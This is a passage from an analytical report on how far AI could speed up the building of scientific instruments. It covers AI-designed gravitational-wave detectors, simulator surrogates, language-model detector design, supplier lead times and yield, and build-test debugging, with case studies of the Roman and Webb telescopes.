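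The team estimates that ten mirrors and beamsplitters can form more than 100 million arrangements, each with its own distances, reflectivities and other settings. They used a template, a grid of beamsplitters with mirrors around each one, to avoid trying the arrangements one by one. A mirror that lets all the light through is equivalent to no mirror, so changing a mirror's transmission can add it to the design or remove it. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and one setting of the grid reproduces Voyager.

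Finesse, a program that gravitational-wave physicists already used, calculated the faintest wave each design could detect at each of 100 frequencies. The score averaged the logarithm of these values and subtracted penalties for laser power that would damage or distort the components. Other limits kept the designs roughly within reach of planned technology, with no path longer than four kilometres and no suspended mirror heavier than 200 kilograms.

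The search program ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel, starting mostly from the better designs in a large pool and making small random changes. It also removed components that made no difference to the result. The whole search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, which would be about two months on 1,000 processors.

To make the comparison fair, the team also optimised more than 50 settings of the Voyager design for each target, so a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. The search found 59 such designs, usually rounded to 50 in the paper. Most of them target the collision of two neutron stars. The largest improvement in sensitivity at any one frequency ranged from a factor of 2.2 to 5.3, depending on the target. The best neutron-star design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it would detect collisions 4.1 times as far away. Because volume grows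 with the cube of distance, it might observe about 69 times as many collisions.

All these improvements are calculated, and as far as published accounts show, nobody has built any of the detectors. Krenn and colleagues say most would not need extreme changes to the existing LIGO sites, so an upgrade could perhaps use one of the layouts. But some depend on unproven parts. Many designs use two lasers where Voyager uses one, and keeping the two beams exactly in step may be too hard with current technology. The team suggests splitting the beam of a single laser instead, which would need its own design work and tests.

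The physicists also had to simplify the designs and work out why they performed well. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reported that humans were still "doing a lot of baby-sitting". More recent systems may reduce this work. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes one that writes computer code instead of producing a single layout. According to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a review of AI in quantum research, physicists can read such code to see the principle behind a design.

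The detector search is better evidence that computers can find new ideas than that they can shorten projects. It includes no comparison with the time human designers would have needed, and it covers only the choice of layout and part of the tolerance analysis. Krenn has applied similar methods to high-resolution microscopes, which are small enough that a laboratory could test a new layout much sooner.

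### Replacing slow simulators

Most of those 1.5 million processor hours went to running Finesse. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by training a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict Finesse's results. They first trained it on a million random designs simulated with Finesse. They then used it to search for better designs, checked those designs with Finesse and added the results to the training data for the next round.

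A surrogate is faster partly because it can calculate how the score would change with every setting in one pass. Finesse can't do this, so an optimiser has to estimate the effect of each setting by running extra simulations. It also has to finish one step before it can begin the next, whereas many computers can check the surrogate's proposals at the same time. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach the same sensitivity for three sizes of detector grid:

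| Grid | Adjustable numbers | Finesse only | With surrogate | Speed-up factor | Finesse runs, without and with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 1.3 | 5.5 million and 2.2 million |
| 2 × 2 | 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | 3.3 | 9.6 million and 2.2 million |
| 3 × 3 | 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | 9.5 | 25.6 million and 2.2 million |

The advantage grows quickly with the size of the problem. The test was easier than a full search for new detectors because the team fixed the size of the grid, the orientation of the beamsplitters and the position of the photodetector in advance.

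Saving 29 hours once would hardly matter to a project that lasts eight years, but it would matter more if the team tried 100 sets of requirements, one after another. At the speeds in the table, the searches would take about 134 days with Finesse alone and 14 days with the surrogate. An observatory could then see how much each requirement would reduce performance before its committee met, which might also shorten the committee's debate.

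### Language models as designers

Somebody has to define the layout, the score and the limits for a search program. Zoccheddu and colleagues note that this work takes a larger share of the total effort as detectors become more complicated. Large language models might do some of it, since they are trained on a great deal of physics text and can work from a description in ordinary language.

Zoccheddu and colleagues tested whether such models could design detectors directly. They gave each model the rules of a design problem and a summary of the best designs so far, and asked for a complete new design. One problem was to design the magnetic spectrometer, and the other was to place sensor layers in a calorimeter, a detector that measures a particle's energy by absorbing the particle. They compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error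 to build designs that score well.

The language models consistently produced designs that made physical sense, without any training on the task, but reinforcement learning produced better final designs. A separate program corrected the language models' designs before simulation, for example by removing overlapping layers and trimming designs that exceeded the budget. Without it, the researchers say, most of the simulations would have been wasted on invalid designs. The language models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so the gap in quality may have narrowed. Both problems were deliberately simplified, and neither method had to deal with cables, cooling or supports.

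Later in the year, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Full Simulations*, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to help design a crystal calorimeter for a future collider. They simulated the detector in Geant4 and included the electronics that record the light from each crystal. The model chose the crystals' width, the length of their front section and an offset in the direction they point. After each round, it received a table of its earlier results and proposed up to 12 new geometries.

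The score was the signal-to-noise ratio divided by the detector's estimated cost to the power of 0.35. Doubling the cost therefore raised the score only if it improved the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 27%, since 2^0.35 ≈ 1.27. The researchers chose this exponent to represent one possible trade-off between performance and cost.

In each of three runs, the model tried 48 geometries and ended with crystals 5 centimetres wide and a front section 10 centimetres long, which were also the best values among all the geometries the researchers had simulated. The offset varied between runs, but the researchers could not distinguish between the offsets from the simulations at that width and length. A scan of the electronics then found settings that would use an estimated 2.8 kilowatts, within a 5-kilowatt budget.

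The agreement between the runs is encouraging, but the problem was small. The model searched over three numbers on a fixed grid, using single electrons at one energy. The researchers compared its efficiency with trying every combination, an easy standard to beat because ordinary optimisation programs also avoid trying everything. They had already written the simulation, the cost estimate and the rules of the search, and they say expert physicists are still needed to keep the model's proposals practical.

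Other systems have started to automate the setup as well. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that reads a paper or a short request, builds a simplified simulation of the experiment and looks for improvements to the detector. *Anubuddhi* (2025) presents a system that designed and simulated 13 standard quantum-optics experiments from one-line requests. Textbooks already contain experiments like these, so the result shows that AI can save an experimenter some preparation, but it is weaker evidence that AI can design something new.

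### When the simulator is wrong

A design search tends to favor designs that exploit the simulator's mistakes. When Krenn and colleagues calculated a detector's sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search produced designs that responded extremely well only in narrow bands around those frequencies, so the detector would have been useless for its real purpose. They solved the problem by using more frequencies.

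The same thing can happen without an obvious flaw in the score. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, but the simulator's estimate of each has a random error of about 5%. The design with the highest estimate will look about 16% better than it is, because its error was the most favorable. With a million designs, the figure rises to about 24%. The effect is much smaller for an engineer who compares five layouts, so the predicted advantage of a computer's design over a human one is likely to be somewhat too large.

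It helps to check the top designs with a better simulator, as Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues did when they passed the surrogate's designs back to Finesse. But the check can't reveal an effect that Finesse also leaves out. Krenn and colleagues, for example, left the thermal noise of the mirror coatings out of their main search. When they calculated it for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short distances between some mirrors. They raised the minimum distance from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam and so reduces the noise, and then optimised the designs again.

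They could correct this on a computer because physicists already understood the noise and knew how to calculate it. X-shooter's team learned about the unwanted heat radiation in its near-infrared arm only after the instrument reached the telescope. Every simulation leaves something out, and often nobody knows an effect matters until it appears in the hardware.

Manufacturing errors are easier to study in advance. Krenn and colleagues took three of their designs, changed one property at a time by 1% or 0.1%, and then readjusted the settings that an operator could change after construction, such as laser power. This recovered most of the lost sensitivity, but a few properties needed very accurate manufacture. Random errors in all the properties at once also reduced the sensitivity, though the team judged the designs "not unreasonably sensitive" to these errors. How hard it is to stay within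 0.1% depends on the part, since that is four metres for a four-kilometre arm but less than 0.005 percentage points for a beamsplitter that should transmit 4.8% of the light.

Krenn and colleagues suggest adding this robustness to the score, so the search would avoid designs that work only when almost perfect. Each design would then need many simulations instead of one, which would make a fast surrogate especially useful.

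### Can simulation replace hardware tests?

Better simulation could save more time after the CDR than before it, because preventing one design mistake can avoid a build-test cycle. Suppose a design depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and each mistake adds a four-month cycle to the critical path. On average, the project will have one mistake and a four-month delay, and its chance of having no mistakes is only 36%. If better simulation and tolerancing cut the chance of each mistake to 1%, the average delay falls to about 25 days and the chance of no mistakes rises to 82%.

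This calculation is probably optimistic. Engineers already simulate the effects they know about, so the faults found in hardware tests tend to be ones that nobody thought to simulate. AI could reduce these too, by checking a design against every fault that earlier teams have reported, but it would need good records of them. Automated design could also introduce more faults if it produces completely new layouts, because engineers who adapt an earlier spectrograph benefit from what its builders learned.

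Settling this would require comparing the number of build-test cycles in similar projects with and without the new design tools. None of the studies above makes that comparison; they report simulated performance, computing time or the number of designs tried. Even the Maryland waveguide, a design ready for fabrication, doesn't show how many tests the tools avoided.

The case for replacing tests with simulation is strongest where simulators are already accurate. *When AI meets quantum information* singles out superconducting qubits, the tiny circuits in some quantum computers, because the finished devices match their designs relatively closely. *Designing particle physics experiments with artificial intelligence* makes a similar point about particle detectors, whose designers can rely on well-understood physics. Simulation will probably replace fewer tests in instruments that depend on hand-polished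 surfaces, glued joints or new materials, at least until somebody has measured how these behave. Better tolerance analysis might have shown how accurate the Orbitrap's electrodes had to be, but Makarov's team would still have needed a workshop that could make them.

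## Making and buying the components

After a design passes its critical design review (CDR), the team's own workshop can make some of the parts within days. Others come from a handful of firms that may take years to deliver, and these lead times often determine when integration can begin. AI that finishes a design sooner lets the team order parts sooner, but it shortens the wait for them only where that time is spent on skilled work.

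### From order to delivery

A lead time starts with the quotation. The team writes a specification, suppliers estimate a price and a delivery date, and the two sides agree a contract. Nearly all of this is labour. Fabricant advises teams to settle their requirements before asking for a detailed quote, because suppliers dislike preparing several unpaid quotes while the design keeps changing. He also warns that the delivery date may slip after the customer has signed, even when the price is fixed.

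Some delays happen because nobody reads the documents. When Fabricant was buying the lenses for a telescope's wide-field corrector, the supplier had trouble shaping one surface and argued that the surface met the specification anyway. Page 26 of the 40-page specification covered this case, and the supplier's staff admitted they had not opened it since writing their proposal. AI could check every stage of the work against such a document at almost no cost.

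The order then waits in a queue. The review that precedes final assembly of MUSE, a NASA solar observatory, slipped from April to September 2026, partly because of late parts. One supplier was late because it had put another customer first, according to GAO. The contractor has planned extra seven-day working weeks, but they won't recover all the lost time. Even catalogue parts can take a long time to arrive if the supplier sells few of them.

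Processing comes next, and it is mostly process-limited because the time depends on how fast glass cools, crystals grow and glue cures. But skilled people choose the temperatures and settings, so AI might find a quicker recipe. Inspection is only partly process-limited, since a measurement may take hours of data collection followed by days of analysis. If the part fails, the supplier has to make it again.

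Suppose a part needs two months for quotation and contract, four in the queue, five in processing and one in inspection. It would arrive after 12 months if it passes inspection the first time. If one part in five fails and each remake goes through the queue again, the supplier needs 1.25 attempts on average, and the average lead time is 2 + 10 × 1.25 = 14.5 months. AI that cut quotation and contract to a week and halved the inspection time would reduce this to about 12 months. If it also helped the supplier cut failures to one in 20, the average would fall to just over ten months, nearly all of it queueing and processing. The total saving would be 29%, almost half of it from fewer remakes.

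### Mirrors and chips

A laboratory at the University of Arizona makes the largest single-piece telescope mirrors, which are 8.4 metres across, for the Giant Magellan Telescope and other telescopes. Its staff load blocks of glass over a honeycomb mould in a furnace, which melts them at about 1,165 °C. The furnace turns about five times a minute during melting, so the liquid surface settles into a shallow bowl. The glass then needs about three months to anneal and cool. If it cooled much faster, the outside would shrink before the inside and leave stresses that could crack the mirror. The time heat takes to escape grows with the square of the thickness, so a wall twice as thick needs about four times as long. The honeycomb's thin walls already make this step much shorter than it would be for a solid disc.

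Skilled work cannot shorten annealing below a minimum time, but polishing takes far longer. Technicians polish the surface, measure it, work out where it is still too high, and polish again, until the remaining errors are a few tens of nanometres. The laboratory cast the first Giant Magellan mirror in July 2005 and finished it in 2012. That mirror took especially long because its lopsided shape required new measuring methods and the laboratory was also working on mirrors for other telescopes. The telescope's builders expected the seventh mirror, cast in 2023, to take about four years. AI could help design the optical tests and plan each polishing run. However, the polishing tool would still have to pass many times over 55 square metres of glass, and the glass must reach an even temperature before anyone can measure it accurately.

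Custom chips are quicker and more predictable. A factory builds a chip in dozens of patterned layers and must finish each one before starting the next, which sets a minimum production time. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, put the average time to make a finished wafer at about 12 weeks, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing can add up to six more weeks. Small customers often share a wafer to split the cost, so they may also have to wait for the next scheduled run. A mistake in the layout means repeating the whole sequence. AI that caught the mistake before production would save four to six months, although production itself would take just as long.

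### Forty-three months for a set of detectors

An infrared detector contains a chip of this kind and a light-sensitive crystal. The main camera on NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope (formerly WFIRST), the Wide Field Instrument, has 18 such detectors, each with 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. *Properties and characteristics of the WFIRST H4RG-10 detectors* (Mosby, Rauscher and colleagues, 2020) describes how the manufacturer, Teledyne, builds them. Teledyne grows a thin layer of mercury cadmium telluride, which turns infrared light into electric charge, on a base of a similar crystal. It joins this layer to a silicon readout chip with tiny bumps of indium and fills the gaps between the bumps with epoxy for strength. It then removes the base and adds a coating that reduces reflections.

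Making a single detector takes at least as long as one lot (a batch that goes through production together) spends in crystal growth, processing and bonding. Testing also takes a minimum amount of time. Even in the dark, a detector produces a small current that adds noise to faint images. In the best trial devices, this current was about one electron per pixel every thousand seconds, and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center took at least four two-hour exposures to measure it. A typical pixel in these devices would collect only about seven electrons per exposure, and faster analysis would not increase that number.

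NASA's planners knew the detectors would take a long time to make. *Wide-Field InfraRed Survey Telescope-Astrophysics Focused Telescope Assets WFIRST-AFTA 2015 Report* (Spergel, Gehrels and colleagues, 2015) allotted 43 months for them, from the start of the batches intended for flight to tests of the complete focal plane, the panel that holds all 18 detectors. It allotted 42.5 months for the whole instrument, from final design through fabrication, integration and testing. If detector production had started with the final design, the focal plane would have been ready half a month after the instrument was due.

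The plan was therefore to start the flight lots early in the 12-month preliminary design phase. If they started on the first day, the focal plane would be ready 31 months into the later period, leaving 11.5 months to install it and test the instrument. Even if AI had completed the rest of the design in a week, the focal plane would not have been ready sooner, because the detectors were on the critical path.

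The project's dates show how closely it followed the 43-month plan. Teledyne won a $23 million contract in 2018 for 24 flight detectors, including six spares, and began production in 2019. *NASA's Roman Space Telescope Selects 24 Flight-Quality Heat-Vision 'Eyes'* (Balzer, 2021) reported that NASA had certified all 24 by June 2021. In December 2021, Teledyne announced that it had delivered 28. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs Roman's science operations, gives the dates of later tests in *WFI Ground Testing Campaigns*. The first test of the assembled focal plane, in December 2022, showed that three detectors had deteriorated. The team replaced them with spares, and the focal plane had passed all its tests by May 2023.

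That is 41 to 52 months, depending on when in 2019 production began, compared with a planned 43. The estimate was fairly good, considering that NASA had to revise the mission's schedule in 2021 because of the pandemic. BAE Systems, which assembled the instrument, had shipped it by August 2024, according to SatNews' *BAE Systems completes testing, ships primary instrument for Roman Space Telescope* (2024), so the gap between a tested focal plane and a finished instrument was about 15 months instead of 11.5.

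The team had done most of its learning before the 43 months began, which may partly explain the accuracy. It built six trial devices in the 2012 fiscal year, four of which worked well enough to study in detail, and then tested 14 more from three lots to choose a pixel design. Counted from the first trial devices, the focal plane took about eleven years. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for the mission to be ready to buy the detectors. The team planned to finish its last trial lot by September 2016, and flight production started more than two years later.

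The detectors also took surprisingly long to get through testing after they were made. Certifying 24 of them took 18 to 29 months from the start of production, and getting a set through the focal plane tests took another 23. Some of this time was spent waiting for equipment. Goddard's test chamber held four detectors, so testing all 28 with electronics like those that would fly took seven rounds, from June 2021 to February 2022. A second chamber might have saved about four months if nothing else was holding up the focal plane. STScI notes that the team also used these rounds to adjust the electronics for each detector, skilled work that AI might do faster.

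### Yield, and running lots side by side

Most detectors made for space aren't good enough to fly. According to *Large Focal Plane Arrays for Future Missions* (2009), projects typically bought many lots to get as few as four flight detectors, a yield below 10%. The Roman Space Telescope's team required a trial lot with a yield above 20% before starting flight production. By April 2020 it had tested 24 flight devices that had passed Teledyne's screening, and had accepted six, a yield of 25%.

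Mosby and colleagues expected 72 such devices and judged the yield on track to provide the 18 required. But 18 is the average result if each device has an independent 25% chance of passing. The probability of getting at least 18 would then be about 54%, and of getting at least 24, enough to include the spares, about 7%. Teledyne eventually delivered 28, so either the yield rose or Teledyne made more devices than expected. A plan based on average yield has roughly even odds of needing another lot, which can add months to the critical path.

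A team that needs many detectors can run several lots at once. Suppose it needs 18 good ones, and each lot takes five months and yields exactly two. The team then needs nine lots. Running three at a time takes 15 months, and running all nine at once takes five, but a flaw in the shared recipe could then ruin every lot. The table shows what happens if such a flaw appears in the first round and the team corrects it before the next. It also includes a compromise of one pilot lot, then the other eight together.

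| Plan | Months without a flaw | Months with a flaw | Lots without a flaw | Lots with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 45 | 50 | 9 | 10 |
| Three at a time | 15 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| One pilot lot, then eight | 10 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| All nine at once | 5 | 10 | 9 | 18 |

Running all the lots at once is the fastest plan, even if they share a flaw, provided the team can pay for nine more. If it can't, it may have to wait for a new grant, which could make this plan the slowest of the four. The pilot lot always adds five months, but it saves 8*p* lots on average, where *p* is the chance of a shared flaw. When *p* is 25%, that is two lots.

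The team may also learn how to improve the yield from the pilot lot's test results. If the yield rises from two good detectors per lot to three, the team needs only six more lots instead of eight. AI could shorten the weeks of analysis between rounds that this learning requires. It could also make a flaw less likely. If better simulation reduced *p* from 25% to 5%, the pilot would save only 0.4 lots on average, and many teams would rather skip it and finish five months earlier, even though each lot would still take as long to process.

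Roman's team tried eight pixel designs in one round by dividing each trial detector into sixteen squares and making each design twice. It also varied the surface treatment, the chemical doping and the epoxy between devices. Testing the eight designs one after another would have taken eight rounds. The milestones for successive rounds in Spergel and colleagues' plan were five to twelve months apart, so testing the designs together probably saved several years.

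A pilot lot protects only against flaws that its tests can reveal. The three Roman detectors that deteriorated had passed their acceptance tests. Investigators traced much of the damage to tiny voids that formed as the crystal grew, where heat later caused impurities to move. The spares helped more than a pilot lot would have. One replacement, device 20829, was among the first detectors NASA had accepted by April 2020, and it was available when the team needed it almost three years later.

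Another approach is to make more detectors in each round. The 2009 account of large focal planes discusses an instrument that would need 540 flight detectors. At a yield of 10%, that means making 5,400. It estimates that processing tens or hundreds of detectors together as whole wafers cuts the time and labour almost tenfold. The detectors also vary less because they all get the same treatment.

### When only one firm can make the part

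Parallel lots don't help if the only supplier is busy or loses interest. In 2020, Smee and Hill listed several components that only one or two firms could supply, including coatings for large optics, detectors and large holographic gratings, which spread light into its colours. Only one company made large holographic gratings good enough for their instruments, and even those distorted the light enough to cause problems. A second company's gratings were less efficient, and a university laboratory made only small ones.

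The market for parts such as large gratings and detectors is tiny. The laser needed to make large gratings is expensive, and astronomers don't buy enough gratings to pay for a better laser. Teledyne had a monopoly on science-grade detectors of the kind the Roman Space Telescope uses, and had bought two of the main makers of visible-light detectors. Smee and Hill complain mostly about the high prices, but relying on a single supplier also puts the schedule at risk. They point out that a change of staff or management can quickly change the quality of a product.

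AI might help a new firm to learn the process, although it would still need the equipment and enough customers. It could also make the problem worse. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with orders arriving at random and jobs of varying length, the average wait before work starts is

*W* = *S* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *S* is the average length of a job and *u* is the fraction of time the supplier is busy. A supplier that is busy 80% of the time has a queue of four job lengths. If faster design brings it an eighth more orders, it is busy 90% of the time and the queue grows to nine job lengths. For jobs that take a month each, the extra wait is five months. Real suppliers can hire staff, work longer hours or turn orders away, so the formula exaggerates what would happen over several years. But if AI speeds up design for everyone at once, some of the time saved in design will probably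 reappear as waiting at the few suppliers that everyone uses.

### Ways round the wait

Adding spare capacity directly shortens a queue. By the same formula, a supplier that added a second production line might cut its wait from nine job lengths to one or less. But machines and trained people would then stand idle for much of the time, which a small supplier can rarely afford unless a customer pays for them.

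Using an existing component can eliminate its lead time. Roman's telescope, with its 2.4-metre mirror, came from the National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy satellite agency, which no longer needed it. It collects almost three times as much light as the telescope NASA first planned. But it was not designed for this mission, so engineers had to reshape the mirror's surface. Its secondary mirror and supports also block some of the incoming light, which causes problems for Roman's other instrument, a coronagraph that hides a star's glare to reveal nearby planets. The usual method of making one of the coronagraph's masks did not suit a telescope with these obstructions, so NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to develop another method.

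Roman's detectors reused a readout chip developed for visible light and prepared for a Navy satellite. The team did not have to design a chip from scratch, but the first trial lot had about 20% more readout noise than they wanted. Some later devices glowed faintly along one edge, and the team planned to revise the chip.

A team can also order early, as Roman's did, but the requirements may change after production has started, leaving the project with the wrong part. Years of trial lots made this less likely for Roman, and the risk would be greater for a project with a newer technology. While waiting for the real part, a team can work with a stand-in. Roman's planners proposed aligning the camera's optics with a cheaper panel of visible-light detectors and installing the flight panel afterwards. That requires building a second panel and repeating some of the alignment checks.

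Accepting less perfect parts would raise the yield. *Large Focal Plane Arrays for Future Missions* recommends investigating looser criteria for choosing flight detectors. Astronomers would then have more bad pixels to correct or discard. How many they can tolerate depends partly on simulation, which AI could help with. But a team that relaxes a limit too far may not find out until the instrument is in space.

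3D printing works well for brackets, housings and trial versions of mechanical parts, which a team can have in hours or days instead of waiting for a workshop. Fabricant recommends it for testing ideas. Printed parts tend to be rougher and less accurate than machined ones, and many plastics release gas in a vacuum. Printed metal is stronger but usually needs machining where it has to fit precisely. 3D printing doesn't help with making polished mirrors or detector crystals.

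In electronics, a team can sometimes replace a custom chip with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange by loading a new file. A change then takes minutes or hours instead of another run through the factory. FPGAs generally use more power and run more slowly than custom chips, which may rule them out inside a cold detector or a battery-powered instrument. Reprogramming electronics can also rescue finished hardware. In 2025, a communication fault stopped one of Roman's 18 detectors from sending data during a test of the assembled spacecraft. GAO reports that the team worked around the fault by reprogramming the system that controls the detectors instead of replacing the part.

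Some laboratory instruments now consist almost entirely of reprogrammable electronics. Liquid Instruments sells a box called Moku that can serve as several kinds of test instrument, depending on the software loaded onto it. In July 2026 the company introduced GenInst Studio, which uses AI agents to turn a written request into a customised instrument for the same box. Elektroniknet's *AI creates application-specific test instruments* reports the company's claim that engineers don't need to program the FPGA themselves and that the software guides them from specification through validation to deployment. The announcement does not measure how long the work takes or how often the resulting instruments are correct.

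If the tool works as described, anyone who already owns the box would no longer have to wait for fabrication. The hardware would still limit the instrument, because software can't make the input circuits less noisy or let them handle faster signals than the manufacturer designed them for. The approach suits instruments that are new in how they process a signal, such as a new kind of filter or a laser controller. A spectrograph or an infrared camera depends on its optics and detectors, which the team still has to order and wait for.

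## Assembly, integration and debugging

After the optics and detectors arrive, the team has to make them work together. This work falls between the critical design review (CDR) and delivery, when most of the overrun on NASA instruments occurred. Each fault starts another build-test cycle, and a complicated instrument may need many cycles.

### From tested parts to a working instrument

Engineers first test each subsystem on a bench, where they can reach every connector and swap a bad part quickly. They then mount the subsystems in a common structure and connect the cables, cooling lines and control software. The order matters because a part installed late often blocks access to one installed early. Most of this is skilled handwork, but some steps, such as gluing, include a fixed wait. Burgett (2012), in *PS2*, describes an example from the second telescope of Pan-STARRS, a survey in Hawaii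 that looks for asteroids and other objects that move or change. To save time, engineers planned to glue the supports onto the main mirror before the telescope's structure arrived. They couldn't do the same for the secondary mirror, so assembly on the mountain had to begin with gluing.

Next, the team aligns the optics, which in a wide-field telescope like Pan-STARRS must be in position to within a few tens of micrometres. Engineers measure the image, work out which mirror is out of place, move it and measure again. The team then runs environmental tests to check that the instrument can withstand the conditions it will meet. For a spacecraft, these are shaking, loud noise and a cold vacuum. An instrument that hangs from a telescope has to cope with tilting and changes of temperature. Finally, the team installs the instrument where it will be used and commissions it.

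Installation and commissioning can take years. *The Commissioning Phase* (Bortoletto, Benetti and colleagues, 2023) describes this work on the Galileo National Telescope, a 3.5-metre Italian telescope in the Canary Islands. The commissioning group took over the telescope at the start of 1997 and spent much of the first six months setting up a workshop, an electronics laboratory and computer networks. Serious work on the telescope began in July 1997. Starlight first reached the focus in June 1998, and routine observations started in April 1999. The work was due to finish around the end of 1997, so the group was about 16 months late.

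The group's main explanation is that nobody had assembled several parts of the telescope before they reached the mountain. The secondary and tertiary mirrors had never been in their frames, nobody had checked the tools for mounting them, and much of the wiring had never run with its final software. The group therefore did a good deal of construction during commissioning, and programmers wrote much of the software on site.

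### Why faults surface late

Bench tests reveal only faults that occur under bench conditions. On the first Pan-STARRS telescope, the sky looked too bright in some images because moonlight was scattering off the baffles onto the detector. The team did not discover this until commissioning and early operation, because the fault occurred only in a complete telescope on a moonlit night. They fixed it by adding ribs to the baffles, changing their surface material and using the dome's shutter as a shield.

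Other faults arise when two parts affect each other. A motor can pass its own test and still put electrical noise into a detector that also passed. An instrument with eight subsystems has 28 pairs, and engineers can test few of them before they assemble the whole instrument.

One fault can also hide another. A camera with a stuck shutter can't show that its images are blurred. Noise works in a similar way, because independent sources of strength *a*, *b* and *c* combine to give a total of

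√(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²).

Independent noise sources add as the square root of the sum of their squares, so sources of strength 10, 3 and 1 give a total of 10.5. Removing the source of strength 3 lowers the total to 10.0, a change the team could easily miss. Removing the strongest source instead lowers it to 3.2, and the source of strength 3 then accounts for nearly all the remaining noise. Teams therefore often find another problem once they have fixed the worst one.

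Repairs can be slow even when the diagnosis is clear. The Galileo telescope rotates on 24 pads that float on a film of oil. In February 1998 the motors needed far too much force to turn it, with a peak every 15 degrees. The pads are also 15 degrees apart, which pointed to one rough spot on the track rubbing against each pad in turn. Software could find such a pattern in seconds, but the group still had to grind the track and all 24 pads smooth, which was delicate work done over March and April.

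### A simple model of debugging time

Debugging time is roughly the number of build-test cycles multiplied by the length of each one:

*T* = *N* × (set-up + test + diagnosis + repair).

A hypothetical cryogenic instrument, which works only when very cold, has 12 faults, and the team finds them one at a time. Each fault takes a 21-day cycle: 11 days of set-up (7 to cool the instrument and 4 to warm it), 2 of testing, 5 of diagnosis and 3 of repair. The 12 cycles take 252 days. The table shows what happens if AI cuts diagnosis to half a day, if the team finds two faults in each cool-down and deals with them in parallel, or both.

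| Case | Cycles | Days per cycle | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault at a time | 12 | 21 | 252 |
| Diagnosis in half a day | 12 | 16.5 | 198 |
| Two faults per cool-down | 6 | 21 | 126 |
| Both changes | 6 | 16.5 | 99 |

Diagnosis that is ten times faster saves 54 days, while halving the number of cycles saves 126. Even instant diagnosis would leave 192 days, so the number of cycles matters more here than the speed of thought. (The totals leave out the last cool-down, which shows that the instrument finally works and adds nine days to each.)

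Engineers could also find some faults earlier by testing subsystems in a small chamber. Suppose the chamber cools in a day and warms in a day, so that a cycle takes 12 days. If these tests catch six of the 12 faults, those six take 72 days and the other six take 126, for a total of 198 days. Half-day diagnosis gives the same total, but the small chamber does it without AI. Running several small chambers in parallel would reduce the total further, and better simulation might prevent some of the faults.

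An accurate diagnosis can save more time than a fast one, because each wrong diagnosis adds a full cycle. If one in four diagnoses is wrong, the team needs an average of 16 cycles, or 336 days. An AI system that was wrong just as often but took half a day per diagnosis would reduce this to 264 days. One that took the full five days but was always right would reduce it to 252 days.

A team can also keep the instrument cold after finding a fault and look for others. Finding a second fault in three more days of searching avoids another 21-day cycle, so the search saves time on average if it has more than a one-in-seven chance of success. In practice, people often warm up at once because they want to fix the fault they know about.

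A team can find fewer faults per cycle when some faults hide others. If the 12 faults form four layers of three, and each layer hides the next, the team needs at least four cycles, or 66 days if diagnosis takes half a day per cycle. If each fault hides the next, the team needs 12 cycles however good its diagnosis, unless it can work around a fault without warming up the instrument. Loading new control software might work around an electronic fault, but not a cracked lens.

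AI can shorten debugging least when a fault is intermittent. Suppose a detector fails at random, on average once every ten days. If a repair didn't work, the chance that the detector would still run for *t* days without failing is *e*^(−*t*/10), which falls to 5% after 30 days. The team therefore has to wait a month to be fairly sure that the repair worked. It could save most of that month by finding what triggers the failure, such as a particular vibration, and reproducing that trigger on purpose.

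### The Webb telescope: three years late in testing

The James Webb Space Telescope, NASA's large infrared observatory, was built in two halves. One held the 6.5-metre mirror and the scientific instruments, and the other held the spacecraft and a folding sunshield the size of a tennis court. In 2017 engineers tested the telescope half in a huge vacuum chamber in Houston for about 100 days, including the time to cool and warm it. At that point, NASA planned to launch in October 2018. The date then moved several times:

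| Announced | New launch date | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Spring 2019 | Assembly of the spacecraft half took longer than planned |
| March 2018 | May 2020 | Damaged thruster valves, tears in the sunshield, and too little time allowed for joining and testing the halves |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | Fasteners that came off the sunshield's covers during a noise test, and the findings of an outside review |
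| July 2020 | October 2021 | The pandemic and further technical problems |

Engineers joined the halves in August 2019 and finished vibration and acoustic tests of the complete observatory in October 2020. It launched on 25 December 2021, after final delays with the rocket and launch preparations. That was just over three years later than NASA had planned when the Houston tests began.

By March 2018 each half of the Webb telescope had met its own requirements, according to R&D World's *NASA's Webb Mission Pushed Back to 2020* (2018), which reprints NASA's announcement. But a review board had found that the project needed more time to join the halves and test the assembled telescope. The sunshield was especially slow work because technicians had to unfold, inspect and refold it by hand after a test.

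Few of these causes seem to involve slow analysis. Technicians had cleaned the thruster valves with an unsuitable solvent, and the loose fasteners were also a workmanship error. AI might have caught the solvent error by comparing the cleaning procedure with the valve maker's instructions. It could also have produced a more realistic schedule, so that the telescope missed its planned date by less, but this would not have finished the telescope any sooner.

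### LIGO: five years from first operation to design sensitivity

The first version of LIGO took a long time to debug even though its basic design was sound. It was meant to sense a change of about one part in 10²¹ in the length of its arms, which for a four-kilometre arm is about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

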